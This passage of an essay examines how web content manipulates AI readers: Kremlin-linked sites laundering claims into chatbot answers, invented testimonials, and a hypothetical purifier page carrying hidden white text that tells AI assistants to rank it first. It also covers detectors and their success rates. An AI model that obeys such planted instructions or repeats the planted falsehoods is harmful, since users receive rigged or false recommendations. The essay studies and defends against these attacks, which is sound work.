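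Miller (2026), who led the study, reports in *AI Manipulation* that the model did what the operation wanted in 16.6% of answers. In another 30.9%, it discussed the claims without warning that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that 52% of answers directly refuted the claims. It also reports that a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations, and cited the foundation as its source.

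The answers cited the operation's material through 437 different links on a network of sites that referred to one another. Demos calls this "synthetic laundering". An AI reader that traced the links back to the foundation would count them as one source with an obvious interest in the matter.

In *Haversack of RAG*, the security blog flyingpenguin accepts that chatbots repeated the stories about one time in six, but objects that the questions were leading and that Demos hadn't shown that Russia rigged the sites for AI. The first objection limits what we can conclude from the 16.6% figure, which comes from questions about the foundation's own stories, and most people never ask about those. The second also has some force. Miller reports that 98% of the audited pages let AI crawlers take their full text, but websites generally admit crawlers unless someone blocks them. The Cipher Brief quotes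 leaked documents about a Russian plan to shape what AI systems will later "know", which makes the intention plausible but doesn't prove it in this case. The intention matters less to the user than the answer, because a story with one interested source behind 437 links is equally weak evidence whether it was written for people or for machines.

Other studies suggest that the risk is greatest where few reliable sources exist to contradict a planted one. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that four chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in almost a fifth of their answers about the war in Ukraine. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) looked at subjects that mainstream media hardly cover, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers.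 The studies used different questions and measures, so the gap between the two figures may be misleading, but it fits the success of Liu and colleagues' invented concept.

### What consumer law forbids

Much of this is already illegal when a company does it to sell something. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from creating or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. It also bans a company from pretending that a website it controls offers independent reviews of products like its own, as happened with the five sleep blogs. The rule may not cover version E's specialist, because it applies to testimonials from consumers and celebrities. But the FTC's general ban on deceptive advertising would still apply, and under its guidelines an expert who endorses a product must have the relevant expertise.

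The European Union's directive on unfair commercial practices has banned false consumer reviews and endorsements since May 2022, including those a company pays others to submit. It also forbids traders from posing as consumers, which an employee would do by praising the purifier on a forum under an invented name.

These laws protect consumers, so it's unclear whether they cover text that only machines read. A fake review on a public page is illegal even if the company wrote it mainly for AI readers. If the company instead puts the invented testimonial in a data feed that no shopper sees, it could argue that nobody read or believed the message, because the FTC's rule defines a consumer testimonial partly by what consumers are likely to believe about it. But the assistant's answer still passes the lie on to a shopper, as the company hoped. The FTC's general ban on practices likely to mislead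 consumers seems broad enough to cover this. The European ban probably applies more easily, since it covers any conduct directly connected with selling to consumers and doesn't require proof that a particular fake review misled anyone.

Other fabrications fall outside consumer law. A job applicant who makes up a reference isn't selling to a consumer, and neither is a foundation that spreads political stories. Fraud law, employment contracts or sanctions may apply to them, but the FTC's rule on reviews does not.

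### A company that ranks itself first

Suppose the purifier company publishes an article called "The best air purifiers for bedrooms" on its own website. It ranks its model first and the two rivals second and third. The company's name is at the top, and the company states in the first sentence that it makes the winning purifier. The article contains no false claims and no invented witness.

A person who reads the page will see an advertisement in the form of a list. The company's first-place ranking of itself is no better evidence than its other self-praise, but the rest of the list may still be informative. If the company admits that a rival handles larger rooms, the reader can give that a good deal of weight, because a seller has little reason to invent an advantage for a competitor. The second-place ranking is also evidence, but weaker, because the company may have deliberately put a weak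 rival there.

The list becomes misleading when an AI reader leaves out who wrote it and tells a shopper that the purifier "came first in a comparison of bedroom models". As when an assistant repeats an ordinary advertisement, most of the blame belongs to the AI's developer, since the manufacturer named itself in the list's first sentence. The Eurovision Song Contest doesn't let countries vote for themselves, and a similar rule would help here. An AI reader could collect such lists from every manufacturer and ignore where each one ranked its own product.

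The company would lose this defence if it wrote that "our experts tested twelve models" when nobody had tested any, because those experts would be fabricated witnesses like the lung specialist. It would also lose the defence if it paid five blogs to publish the same ranking under their own names. Even if the claims about the purifiers stayed the same, a reader that disregarded self-votes would count the company's ranking as five independent votes.

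## Tests for drawing the line, and the norms they give an AI reader

An AI reader can ignore a manufacturer's endorsement of itself because the page shows where the endorsement came from. The other marks of manipulation are harder to identify from the page. They suggest five tests for text written for an AI reader.

- Hiddenness: does the text influence the verdict in a way the user couldn't easily discover?
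- Falsehood: does it state or imply anything untrue?
- Intent: did the author choose the wording to exploit a weakness in the reader?
- Weight: does some feature of the text move the reader further than its evidential weight justifies?
- Objection: would a user who saw how the text won the verdict object?

Some definitions of manipulation combine several of these tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one that the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed in 1980. Its criteria are whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the "putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning what they would presumably want.

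The table applies the five tests to the purifier pages. As before, the user knows how the company wrote each page and doesn't mind that it wants to make a sale.

| Version | Hidden? | False? | Meant to exploit? | Moves the reader too far? | Would the user object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain facts | No | No | No | No | No |
| B: clear headings, real test result | No | No | Depends on the company | Probably not | No |
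| C: confident tone | Only its effect | No | Depends on the company | Yes, with many models | Some users would |
| D: one-sided comparison | Only the omission | No | Depends on the company | Yes, unless the reader asks what is missing | Yes, if the assistant presents it as neutral |
| E: invented specialist | Only the invention | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reader believes it | Yes |
| F: hidden instruction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the reader obeys it | Yes |

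### Where the tests disagree

Version F passes the falsehood test because its white sentence is an order, which is neither true nor false. A rule that banned only false claims would therefore permit one of the two pages users are most likely to resent.

Version E nearly passes the hiddenness test, since anyone who opens the page can read the testimonial. The only hidden fact is that the company made it up. If hiding that were enough to fail, every lie would fail, and the hiddenness test would add nothing to the falsehood test. The test is more useful for influences that leave no trace where a user would look, such as white text or a note planted in an assistant's memory. But honest machine-readable labels are also invisible to most visitors. A remark by Alan Strudler, also quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests telling these labels apart from such influences by asking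 whether the influence works only because the person doesn't know about it. A shopper who read the labels would find the same noise figure as on the page and be no less willing to buy, while one who read the white sentence would stop trusting the recommendation.

The weight test finds errors whether or not anyone is to blame for them. When ChatGPT's model put the same product in its top three twice as often under one brand name as under another, the name had too much influence, but nobody had manipulated the model. The result also depends on which model is reading. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 often ranked the plain description first, and ChatGPT hardly ever did. A rewrite may therefore exploit one AI reader and not affect another. Version F has no effect on a reader that ignores it, although the company still tried to rig the comparison.

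The intent test assigns blame, but two companies can publish identical pages for different reasons, so it works better as a question authors ask themselves. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed conditions for good persuasion in a democracy, and one rules out appealing to reasons the persuader doesn't accept. The purifier company could apply this to version C. If it wouldn't choose a filter supplier because of a brochure's confident tone, it shouldn't want an AI reader to choose its purifier for that reason.

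The objection test gives the most plausible results across the table, but users can object, or fail to object, for poor reasons. Some dislike all advertising, and some would object to an honest fact because it counted against a brand they like. A user who already owns the winning purifier and likes it may forgive almost anything. Asking users before they know which product won helps, as does asking whether they would accept the same method from every seller. Most people would let all three manufacturers publish real laboratory results. If all three hid orders to rank their own purifier first, the orders would at best cancel out.

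Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tried to measure something similar for AI systems' influence on people. *DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls as its standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens give their views on a policy, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then give their views again. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from earlier American polls and had 4,088 people each talk to one of six AI models. About three quarters discussed the proposals and the rest discussed travel. Across the proposals, changes of opinion after the policy conversations tended to resemble those in the original polls, while the travel conversations showed no such link.

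People can accept this standard without agreeing on which policies are right. An equivalent test for AI readers would give shoppers all the purifier pages, plenty of time and a chance to question the rival manufacturers, then compare their choice with the AI reader's. If version C persuaded the AI reader but not the shoppers, its tone would be influencing the AI reader in a way that informed users don't endorse. A match would be weaker evidence because, as Hewitt and colleagues note about their own results, people can reach the same choice in different ways. Their participants' views also moved slightly further apart after talking to the models, though not significantly more than in the control group, whereas the original polls had brought people closer together.

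### What an AI reader can tell from the text alone

An AI reader that has only a page's text can't fully apply most of these tests. It can recognise an embedded instruction, but it can't tell whether the instruction was in white or black text if the extraction software discarded the colours. It can find contradictions within the page, but it needs other sources to discover that the lung specialist doesn't exist. It can't tell what the company intended, except in occasional cases like version F, where the sentence has no other plausible purpose. It can guess whether the user would object, but the user has probably never thought about the matter.

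The weight test depends least on facts missing from the page. For each passage, the reader can ask whether a company with a poor purifier could have written it just as easily. The answer is yes for "the quiet that a bedroom demands" and "rank this first", and no for a genuine laboratory result. The reader needs some general knowledge of sellers and purifiers, but doesn't need to know what this company was thinking.

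A model that gives too much weight to a confident tone may not notice that it is doing so, and Wan and colleagues' results suggest that asking it won't reveal the error. A better check is to remove or reword the passage that carries no evidence, run the comparison again and see whether the ranking changes. Suppose the reader puts the odds that the purifier is good at 3 to 1 after reading version C, and at 1.5 to 1 after reading version A. The two pages contain the same facts, so the tone has doubled the odds when it should have barely changed them. The check requires a second run, and someone still has to decide which features carry no evidence.

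### Six norms

The weight test supports most of the norms that follow, because an AI reader can apply it without settling questions about blame. None of them amounts to general distrust of what people write, which would make the reader discount honest pages too.

An AI reader should treat an instruction in a document as information, not as a command. The user chose the task, and the author of a retrieved page has no authority to change it. The instruction still shows that somebody tried to influence the result. Sometimes the reader should follow a document's instructions, as when a user asks it to fill in a form, but there the authority comes from the user's request. The trap that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set for reviewers is a harder case. It worked only because chatbots obeyed an instruction in a paper, and it would have caught nobody if every chatbot had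 followed this norm. That would be a real loss to conferences, but the norm still seems justified because a model that obeys instructions in strangers' documents is unsafe for almost any other work.

The reader should also weigh reasons and evidence, not presentation. It can extract the claims from every page, note what supports each one, and compare them in the same plain form. Versions A and C would then look identical. Critics can reply that no form is neutral. A doctor who reports the risks of an operation has to give the death rate, the survival rate, or both with one of them first. Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle influences meant to help people choose better, conclude that choosing a framing deliberately isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car. He can't avoid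 bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. An AI reader can also do better than most patients by converting every figure into both forms, so that a 10% death rate and a 90% survival rate count the same.

A harder objection to answer is that presentation is sometimes evidence. A paper full of careless sentences may come from a careless laboratory. The reader can account for this by weighing the carelessness according to its likelihood ratio, which is presumably closer to 1 now that anyone can have a model polish their prose.

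The reader should give a seller's claims less weight than a disinterested source's, but shouldn't dismiss them. The manufacturer usually knows more about its purifier than anybody else, and may be the only source for the price of the filters. How much weight a claim deserves depends on what it says. Praise deserves almost none, a figure that a buyer could easily check deserves a fair amount, and an admission that a rival handles larger rooms deserves nearly full weight. However, giving sellers' claims less weight gives companies a reason to hide their interest, because a manufacturer may avoid the loss of credibility by paying a blogger to publish the same words.

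This is why the reader also needs to check whether its sources are independent. Before it counts five favourable reviews as five pieces of evidence, it should look for shared owners, links to a common original and identical figures or phrases. Checking takes time and often fails, but the more serious objection is that it favours established products. A small company's new purifier may have no independent reviews however good it is. The reader can reduce this unfairness by remembering that new purifiers lack reviews whether they are good or bad, so the lack of reviews should barely change its estimate of a purifier's quality. It should tell the user that the evidence is thin and let them decide how much that matters.

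Rivals should face the same standard. If an AI reader searches for omissions only on the page it already distrusts, it will miss equally important ones elsewhere. It should ask about room size, noise and filter costs for all three purifiers, and run the comparison in more than one order, since some models favour whatever comes first. An equal standard can still favour rich companies if it requires a laboratory test, because that would exclude a manufacturer that couldn't pay for one. The reader should instead judge every company by how well its evidence supports its claims. A company without a laboratory report could offer detailed specifications or reviews by real customers, and a company that claimed to remove every particle would need much better evidence than one that claimed to remove most of them.

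Finally, the AI reader should tell the user when it suspects manipulation that could have changed its verdict, because the user relies on that verdict and usually hasn't seen the pages behind it. But a mistaken warning damages a company in front of a customer, and the company will probably never get a chance to reply. The AI reader can lower this risk by reporting what it found and leaving out the motive. The user can check the claim "This page contains invisible text telling AI assistants to rank the product first", but "this company is trying to manipulate you" may be false if someone else inserted the text. If the AI reader warned about every confident sentence, users would soon stop reading the warnings.

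### What the developers' own rules cover

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published a version of the norm about instructions. OpenAI's is in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The Spec's "chain of command" ranks instructions by authority so that a model can resolve conflicts between them. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) put OpenAI's own fixed rules at the top, followed by instructions from application developers and then from users. Quoted text and tool output, including retrieved web pages, had "No Authority". The model was to ignore such content "unless an applicable higher-level instruction delegates authority to it", an exception that covers the user who asks for help with a form.

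OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged" from the previous version. However, manipulation by third parties is now a separate category of risk. In the October 2025 version it was an example under "misaligned goals", which mentioned a model that follows malicious instructions hidden in a website. The Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

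The October 2025 wording must mean that the model shouldn't treat web pages as a source of instructions. Taken literally, it would have the model ignore the pages altogether, and then the model couldn't use them to answer questions. But a ranking of instructions can't settle how much the information on a page should influence the model, and versions C, D and E contain no instructions. The October 2025 version also says that content with less authority shouldn't change how the model interprets its principles, whether that content is an order or a moral appeal. But an invented specialist makes the purifier look better than it is without challenging any of those principles.

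OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the revision as a way to help models use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address the situation. Persuasion without instructions seems to be such a situation, and some of the new Spec's general values apply to it. One is honesty, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. An assistant that followed this would say "according to the manufacturer" before repeating version D's comparisons.

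The revision also adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. This is sensible when the memories are genuine, but it also gives advocates more to gain from planting a preference through a web page.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models likewise tells Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information. It also tells Claude to use judgement about such material and to be more sceptical of unreliable websites than of well-established tools. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. In principle, an appeal to judgement covers versions C, D and E, which call for as much scepticism as an unreliable website. But it doesn't specify how sceptical to be about a confident tone or a comparison that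 leaves out half the facts.

### Ignoring, distrusting and punishing

An AI reader that finds the white sentence in version F can ignore it and judge the purifier on the rest of the page, trust the rest of the page less, or punish the company by ranking the purifier lower than the evidence warrants. People easily confuse these responses, but each needs a different justification.

To ignore the sentence, an AI reader only has to judge that it carries no evidence about the purifier. This is fair even if the company is innocent (a web designer may have added the sentence without asking), because the company loses only an advantage it shouldn't have had. Google's treatment of outsiders' sections in the European Economic Area likewise removes an advantage without imposing a penalty.

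A trick justifies distrusting the whole page only if it is evidence that the other claims are unreliable. That evidence is strong in version E, because a company that invents a specialist might well invent a laboratory result. It is very weak in version C, where a confident tone has little to do with whether the noise figure is correct. Version F falls in between, because the company has shown that it is willing to cheat but hasn't yet lied about its product.

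We can estimate how much distrust is appropriate. Imagine that version F also contained version B's laboratory result, which from an honest company has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a company which hides instructions would also publish an invented result, whatever its purifier was like. Then

likelihood ratio = (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.86 / 0.37 ≈ 2.3

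The result still counts in the purifier's favour, but much less than before. If the reader finds the same figures on the laboratory's own website, the ratio returns to 8, because a hidden sentence on the manufacturer's page is no reason to doubt the laboratory. This kind of distrust is a reason to check the figures, and it should end once the check succeeds.

Punishment needs much more: a rule that the author could have known about, good evidence of who broke it, and someone with the authority to enforce it. ICML had all three when it deleted reviews by people who had used AI after agreeing not to. Sören Auer lacked good evidence when he rejected a NeurIPS paper because of hidden text that the conference had inserted. An AI reader that works on one question at a time usually lacks good evidence too. It can't ask the company for an explanation, and the company can't appeal its decision.

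A reader that punishes hidden instructions is also open to a new kind of attack. If a rival posts a customer review on the purifier's page with an instruction hidden in it, the reader will demote the purifier. The rival gains nothing if the reader ignores the instruction.

The argument for punishment is deterrence. Let g be what a company gains when a trick goes unnoticed, and d the chance that the reader detects it. If readers only ignore the tricks they detect, the company can expect to gain (1 − d) × g, which is above zero unless detection is perfect. Since a white sentence costs almost nothing to write, trying it is always worthwhile. With a penalty L for those who are caught, the expected gain is

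(1 − d) × g − d × L

This falls below zero only when L exceeds g × (1 − d) / d. If readers detect 80% of tricks, the penalty only has to exceed a quarter of the gain. If they detect 20%, it has to exceed four times the gain, and any company penalized by mistake bears that larger penalty too.

So somebody probably has to punish the worst cases, but it doesn't have to be the AI reader. A search engine operator can compare thousands of pages from the same company, write to the company and reverse a penalty that turns out to be wrong. Regulators and conference organisers can do the same in their own fields. The AI reader can help by telling them what it found.

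### A good purifier with a bad page

These responses matter most when the better product has the less fair page. Suppose the company's purifier is the best one for a small bedroom, and its page includes both the genuine laboratory result and the white sentence. A rival's purifier is clearly worse, but its page is completely fair and admits that the machine removes smoke slowly.

If a reader starts with even odds that the company's purifier is good and only ignores the white sentence, it gives the laboratory result its full ratio of 8 and arrives at a probability of 89%. A reader that also distrusts the page uses the ratio of 2.3 and arrives at 70%. If sellers of poor purifiers hide instructions twice as often as sellers of good ones, the white sentence is itself evidence against the product, which halves the odds and lowers the probability to 54%. If the rival's candid description leaves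 its purifier at 30%, the company's purifier still ranks higher, and the user gets the better machine.

With a rival at 60%, however, the distrustful reader would recommend the worse purifier. That mistake is reasonable given the evidence, and the company is to blame for it. The reader can often avoid it by looking for the result on the laboratory's website. If the result is there, the probability rises to 80% and the better purifier ranks first again, even though the white sentence still counts against it.

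The user did nothing wrong and shouldn't lose the better purifier as punishment for the company's conduct. Excluding it would leave this user with a worse product, mainly so that other people might meet fewer tricks in future. That may be justified when a platform applies a published rule, but an assistant that does it without telling the user has replaced the comparison they asked for, much as the white sentence was meant to do.

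The good outcome does not excuse the company either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a friend who manipulates a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. The friend may have been right to do so, all things considered, but it would still have been better to find another way. The purifier company has a much weaker excuse, since it had a genuine laboratory result to offer and added the white sentence anyway.

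The answer changes when honesty is part of what the user is looking for. An employer choosing an accountant will care that an applicant hid instructions in a CV, because an accountant's work depends on honesty. Journal editors have a similar reason to care about hidden text in a paper, since they can't repeat most experiments and have to trust the authors' account. In these cases the trick is evidence about the quality being judged, so a lower ranking needn't be a punishment. How well an air purifier works doesn't depend on whether its web page was written honestly, although an honest manufacturer may be more likely to honour the warranty.

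The rival with the fair page shouldn't get a bonus for fairness either, just as the truthful pages in the SafeGEO experiment got none. But its fairness does make it more credible, so the reader can take its noise figure almost at face value. A user whose needs suit the slower machine will also find out about it easily.

Some users would rather not buy from a company that hides text for machines, even if its purifier is better. An assistant might predict this and leave the purifier out without telling the user. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the new Model Spec tells models to help users think a choice through, but not to act on a predicted decision as if the user had already made it. The assistant can recommend the better purifier, mention the hidden text, and name the rival as the alternative. A shopper who cares about the company's behaviour can then choose the rival, knowing that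 it clears smoke more slowly.

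## Detecting manipulative content

A user can check a warning about hidden text by looking for the text, but an invented specialist or a tone that sways models is harder to identify. Researchers have therefore built programs to detect such things automatically. These detectors score each text and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Most learn to score from labelled examples, so what a flag means depends on how those examples were labelled.

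The labels can record three properties: whether someone optimised the text for AI systems, whether it says anything false, and whether it manipulates its reader. Version B of the purifier page may be optimised, but it is true and fair. If an employee mistypes the noise level on version A as 20 decibels, the page becomes false, though nobody has optimised it or tried to manipulate anyone. A perfect fact-checker would miss version F because its white sentence states nothing false. If version B is optimised, a perfect detector of optimisation would flag it despite its fairness. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adds that the features optimisers favour, such as statistics and citations, are also typical of good, honest pages.

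### Detecting optimization

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can recognise optimisation. They collected 400 web pages from before October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, when hardly anyone had a reason to write for AI answers. A model made a second version of each page by polishing its grammar and phrasing, and a third by writing a new article from a summary of the page. These 1,200 texts were the unoptimised controls. The researchers then used eight families of optimisation methods, including one that two people applied by hand, to turn human-written and AI-written controls into 2,000 optimised texts, for a total of 3,200.

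Some texts in the optimised group are ordinary pages with an added instruction to favour the source, much like version F, while others have clearer wording or more statistics. Even a correct flag therefore doesn't distinguish version F from version B.

Chu and colleagues score detectors by F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are optimised, and recall is the share of optimised texts that the detector flags:

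F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.770, with a precision of 63% and a recall of 100%, because 602 of the 962 test texts were optimised. The table compares this program with four real detectors. The last two columns, calculated from the study's accuracy figures, show how often each one wrongly flagged a control.

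| Detector | F1 | AI-written controls flagged | Human-written and AI-polished controls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 0.770 | 100% | 100% |
| Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing | 0.876 | 81% | 4% |
| Word frequencies | 0.880 | 63% | 7% |
| ModernBERT, ordinary training | 0.862 | 28% | 1% |
| ModernBERT, trained on pairs | 0.944 | 12% | 1% |

Pangram has a high F1, but it flagged four in five of the AI-written articles that nobody had optimised. This isn't a fault, since Pangram is built to recognise AI writing. Its F1 is probably high because AI models also produced most of the optimised texts. It caught only half of the texts that people had optimised by hand. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, given a description of the task but no examples, caught 4% and 7% of the hand-optimised texts, although they caught 99% of those that used attacks based on Nestaas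 and colleagues' work.

To discourage detectors from relying on signs of AI writing, Chu and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small language model suited to classifying text, on before-and-after pairs. An optimised text should score at least 2 points higher than its original, and an AI-polished text should score the same as its original. Training adds a penalty when the scores depart from this:

penalty = max(0, 2 − (optimised score − original score)) + |polished score − original score|

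Both texts in a pair come from the same source, so the model can't lower the penalty by detecting whether a person or an AI wrote that source. With this training, precision rose from 93% to 97%, recall from 80% to 92%, and F1 from 0.862 to 0.944. The model would still flag about 12% of an honest publisher's pages if an AI wrote them from scratch, compared with about 1% if a person originally wrote them.

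### How many pages are optimised

Chu and colleagues then ran the detector on live web pages. They took 1,000 searches by real users and the pages that Google Search and Gemini 2.5 Flash had returned for them. Of the 10,095 pages they could read, the detector flagged 898, or 8.90%. It flagged 11 of 54 Amazon pages and none of 613 Wikipedia pages. It flagged 16.36% of pages with a stated modification date in 2026, up from 7.02% for 2024.

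A detector's mistakes can make such an estimate too high or too low. The standard correction is

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

where the false positive rate is the share of unoptimised pages that the detector wrongly flags. In a separate test on 562 pages, half of them optimised, the detector had a precision of 98.81% and a recall of 88.97%, and it wrongly flagged 3 of the 281 unoptimised pages. With those rates the corrected share is still about 8.9%. But all 281 pages dated from before October 2022. In the first test, where an AI had written a third of the controls, the false positive rate was about 4.4%, and with the rates from that test the corrected share drops to about 5%. The better estimate depends on how many of the live pages an AI wrote, which the study didn't measure.

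The rise since 2024 is uncertain for the same reason. AI-written pages, which the detector is more likely to flag by mistake, have presumably become more common, but that probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If an AI had written every page from 2026 and nobody had optimised any of them, the detector would have flagged about 12%, still less than 16.36%. However, only 19.57% of the pages gave a usable modification date, and the date doesn't show when anyone optimised the page. Chu and colleagues therefore call the rise a descriptive trend and don't treat it as evidence that more publishers are adopting GEO.

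They also had an AI system audit the sources that the flagged pages cited. Of the 898 pages, 489 contained citations. The system rated 69.34% of the 6,663 citations as having low verifiability, nearly always because the cited site had little editorial accountability, as with an anonymous blog or a promotional page. The rating doesn't measure whether the cited claim is true or whether the source supports it. The audit covered only flagged pages, so it can't show that optimised pages cite worse sources than others.

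Chu and colleagues stress that GEO isn't inherently malicious and that a flag doesn't mean a page is false or harmful. They intend the system for transparency and risk analysis, not for automatic blocking. An engine that blocked every flagged page would lose version B along with version F.

### Detecting distortion

A detector that left honest optimization alone would be more useful for enforcement. To test for this, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Counter-GEO-Bench*, compared faithful rewrites with distorting rewrites, which are optimized in the same way but add a false claim. They started with 1,000 questions, each with five pages from Google's top results, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite one page per question in both ways. They kept the questions for which both rewrites passed an automatic quality check, then removed three by hand because their materials were faulty, leaving 247.

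Three AI readers, all models that anyone can download, answered each question from the five pages. Another model scored each answer, giving 1 if it plainly repeated the false claim and 0.5 if it did so partly or with hedging. The average score, called the attack success rate, was 55.7% without any defence. Answers repeated the false claim outright in 32% of cases and partly in another 47%.

General safety filters hardly helped. IBM's Granite Guardian cut the attack success rate by 1.7 percentage points and Meta's Llama Guard 3 by 3.2. These filters screen for harmful content such as abuse or dangerous advice, which a fluent article with a false date doesn't contain. With one AI reader, attacks succeeded slightly more often when Granite Guardian was on. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the filter removing accurate passages that contradicted the false claim.

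Nvidia's NeMo Self-Check has the AI reader check whether its own answer follows from the pages it retrieved. An answer that repeats a falsehood planted in those pages does follow from them, so the check can miss it. With one AI reader, the check blocked 12 answers based on untouched pages and only 8 based on distorted ones. With another, it blocked nearly all the attacks but also 98% of the answers based on untouched pages, so it was useless for telling them apart.

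Zheng and colleagues' own detector, C-GEO Guard, did much better. It cut the attack success rate by 26.5 points, to 29.2%, with almost no effect on the quality of the answers. The detector turns each passage into an embedding and compares it with the average embedding for each of eight kinds of attack, such as fake citations or invented reviews. It blocks the passage if the closest match is close enough.

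They used faithful rewrites as counterexamples in training, and this seems to have worked. The detector blocked 2.16% of passages when the AI reader received a faithful rewrite, and 2.30% when all the pages were untouched. A company that only improved its headings would therefore run no greater risk of losing a passage than one that did nothing. When the AI reader received a distorting rewrite, the detector blocked 10.27% of passages. That figure probably looks low because most of those passages came from the four pages nobody had rewritten.

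The choice of threshold matters a great deal. These are the results on separate data that Zheng and colleagues used to set it:

| Similarity needed to block a passage | Distorting passages caught | Faithful passages blocked | Untouched passages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (their choice) | 64.6% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.84 | 89.5% | 9.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.80 | 95.4% | 13.6% | 16.3% |

They suggest that services in high-stakes areas might prefer a threshold of about 0.84. A medical assistant could reasonably accept losing one honest passage in ten to avoid a false claim about a drug, at least if other pages contain the same information. A shop would have less reason to accept that loss, since the lost passage might be the only description of somebody's product.

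C-GEO Guard recognises passages that resemble the fabricated evidence in its training examples, but doesn't check whether any claim is true. Those examples had a lot in common. The instructions for distorting rewrites required the false claim to appear at least three times, and 222 of the 247 rewrites used fake authority. When GPT-5.5 wrote attacks from different instructions that didn't require repetition, the detector cut their success by 16.2 points, compared with 26.5 for the original attacks on the same AI reader.

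C-GEO Guard might catch a page like version E, which invents a specialist. A page that falsely gave the noise level as 20 decibels in one plain sentence would probably go undetected, and so would version D, which fabricates nothing. Zheng and colleagues didn't test the detector against advocates who know about it and write to avoid it.

### When manipulation is rare

Even a detector aimed directly at manipulation can produce more false flags than correct ones when manipulative text is rare. SCI-Defense, which scores product descriptions for persuasion devices, caught about 93% of the manipulative texts in Yu and colleagues' test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the ordinary ones. If 1,000 of a shop's 100,000 listings were manipulative, a detector with the same error rates would correctly flag about 930 listings and wrongly flag about 1,190.

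| Manipulative listings | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (0.1%) | 93 | 1,199 | 7% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 930 | 1,188 | 44% |
| 10,000 (10%) | 9,300 | 1,080 | 90% |

In every row, the detector catches 93% of manipulative listings and wrongly flags 1.2% of honest ones. If 1% of the 100,000 listings are manipulative, it correctly flags 930 and wrongly flags about 1,190, so most of its flags are wrong. For nine in ten flags to be correct at that level, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1.2% to about 0.1%.

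Nobody knows which row describes a real shop. Chu and colleagues' estimate of 8.90% doesn't answer this, because it includes optimised pages that don't manipulate anyone. The rate may also differ between products, so the same flag could be fairly reliable for dietary supplements and nearly useless for paper clips.

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, describe the same problem for audits of chatbots that covertly influence their users. In one of their tests, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of the answers that showed a particular kind of covert influence and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. When half the answers are of that kind, about 80% of such a detector's flags are correct. When 5% are, the figure is about 18%. (The paper gives 2%, which is the result for a rate of 0.5%.)

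Detection also got worse when the models didn't know what kind of influence to look for. OpenAI's o3 missed 22% of cases when it had a description of the category and 52% when it had only a general one. Claude Opus 4 made the opposite mistake, and its false positive rate rose from 15% to 66%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a platform that screens web pages usually doesn't know what to look for either, since advocates don't say which trick they are using and can invent new ones.

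### Evidence beyond the page

A platform can make its flags more reliable by combining them with other evidence. A flag from the detector in the shop example has a likelihood ratio of 93/1.2, or about 78. If 1% of listings are manipulative, the odds start at 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to about 0.8 to 1, the 44% probability in the table. Suppose the platform then finds a second sign that is ten times as common among manipulative sellers as among honest ones. If the two signs are independent, the odds rise to about 8 to 1 and the probability to 89%.

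A second detector that reads the same text may add very little, because it could make the same mistakes as the first. For example, both might flag a text in which an honest company lists five genuine certificates. Evidence about how a text was published is more likely to be independent of its wording.

Tang and colleagues mapped the Chinese network of paid articles by looking for coordination between accounts, because each article looked ordinary by itself. They counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared titles about the same client with another account, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. A person who judged a sample of accounts without seeing these signals mostly agreed with the rule. Against 72 accounts with a clear label, the rule had a precision and recall of 92.3%.

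Coordination also seems harder to disguise than wording. After a national television programme exposed the business in March 2026, the network published fewer ranked lists. The lists made up 50% of its placements on the video platform Bilibili in December 2025 and 18% in September 2026. A detector trained on them would have missed much of what replaced them, but the accounts kept copying titles and posting about the same clients in the same weeks. Nine AI assistants drew between 4.5% and 20% of the pages they cited from the network, depending on how strictly Tang and colleagues attributed pages to it.

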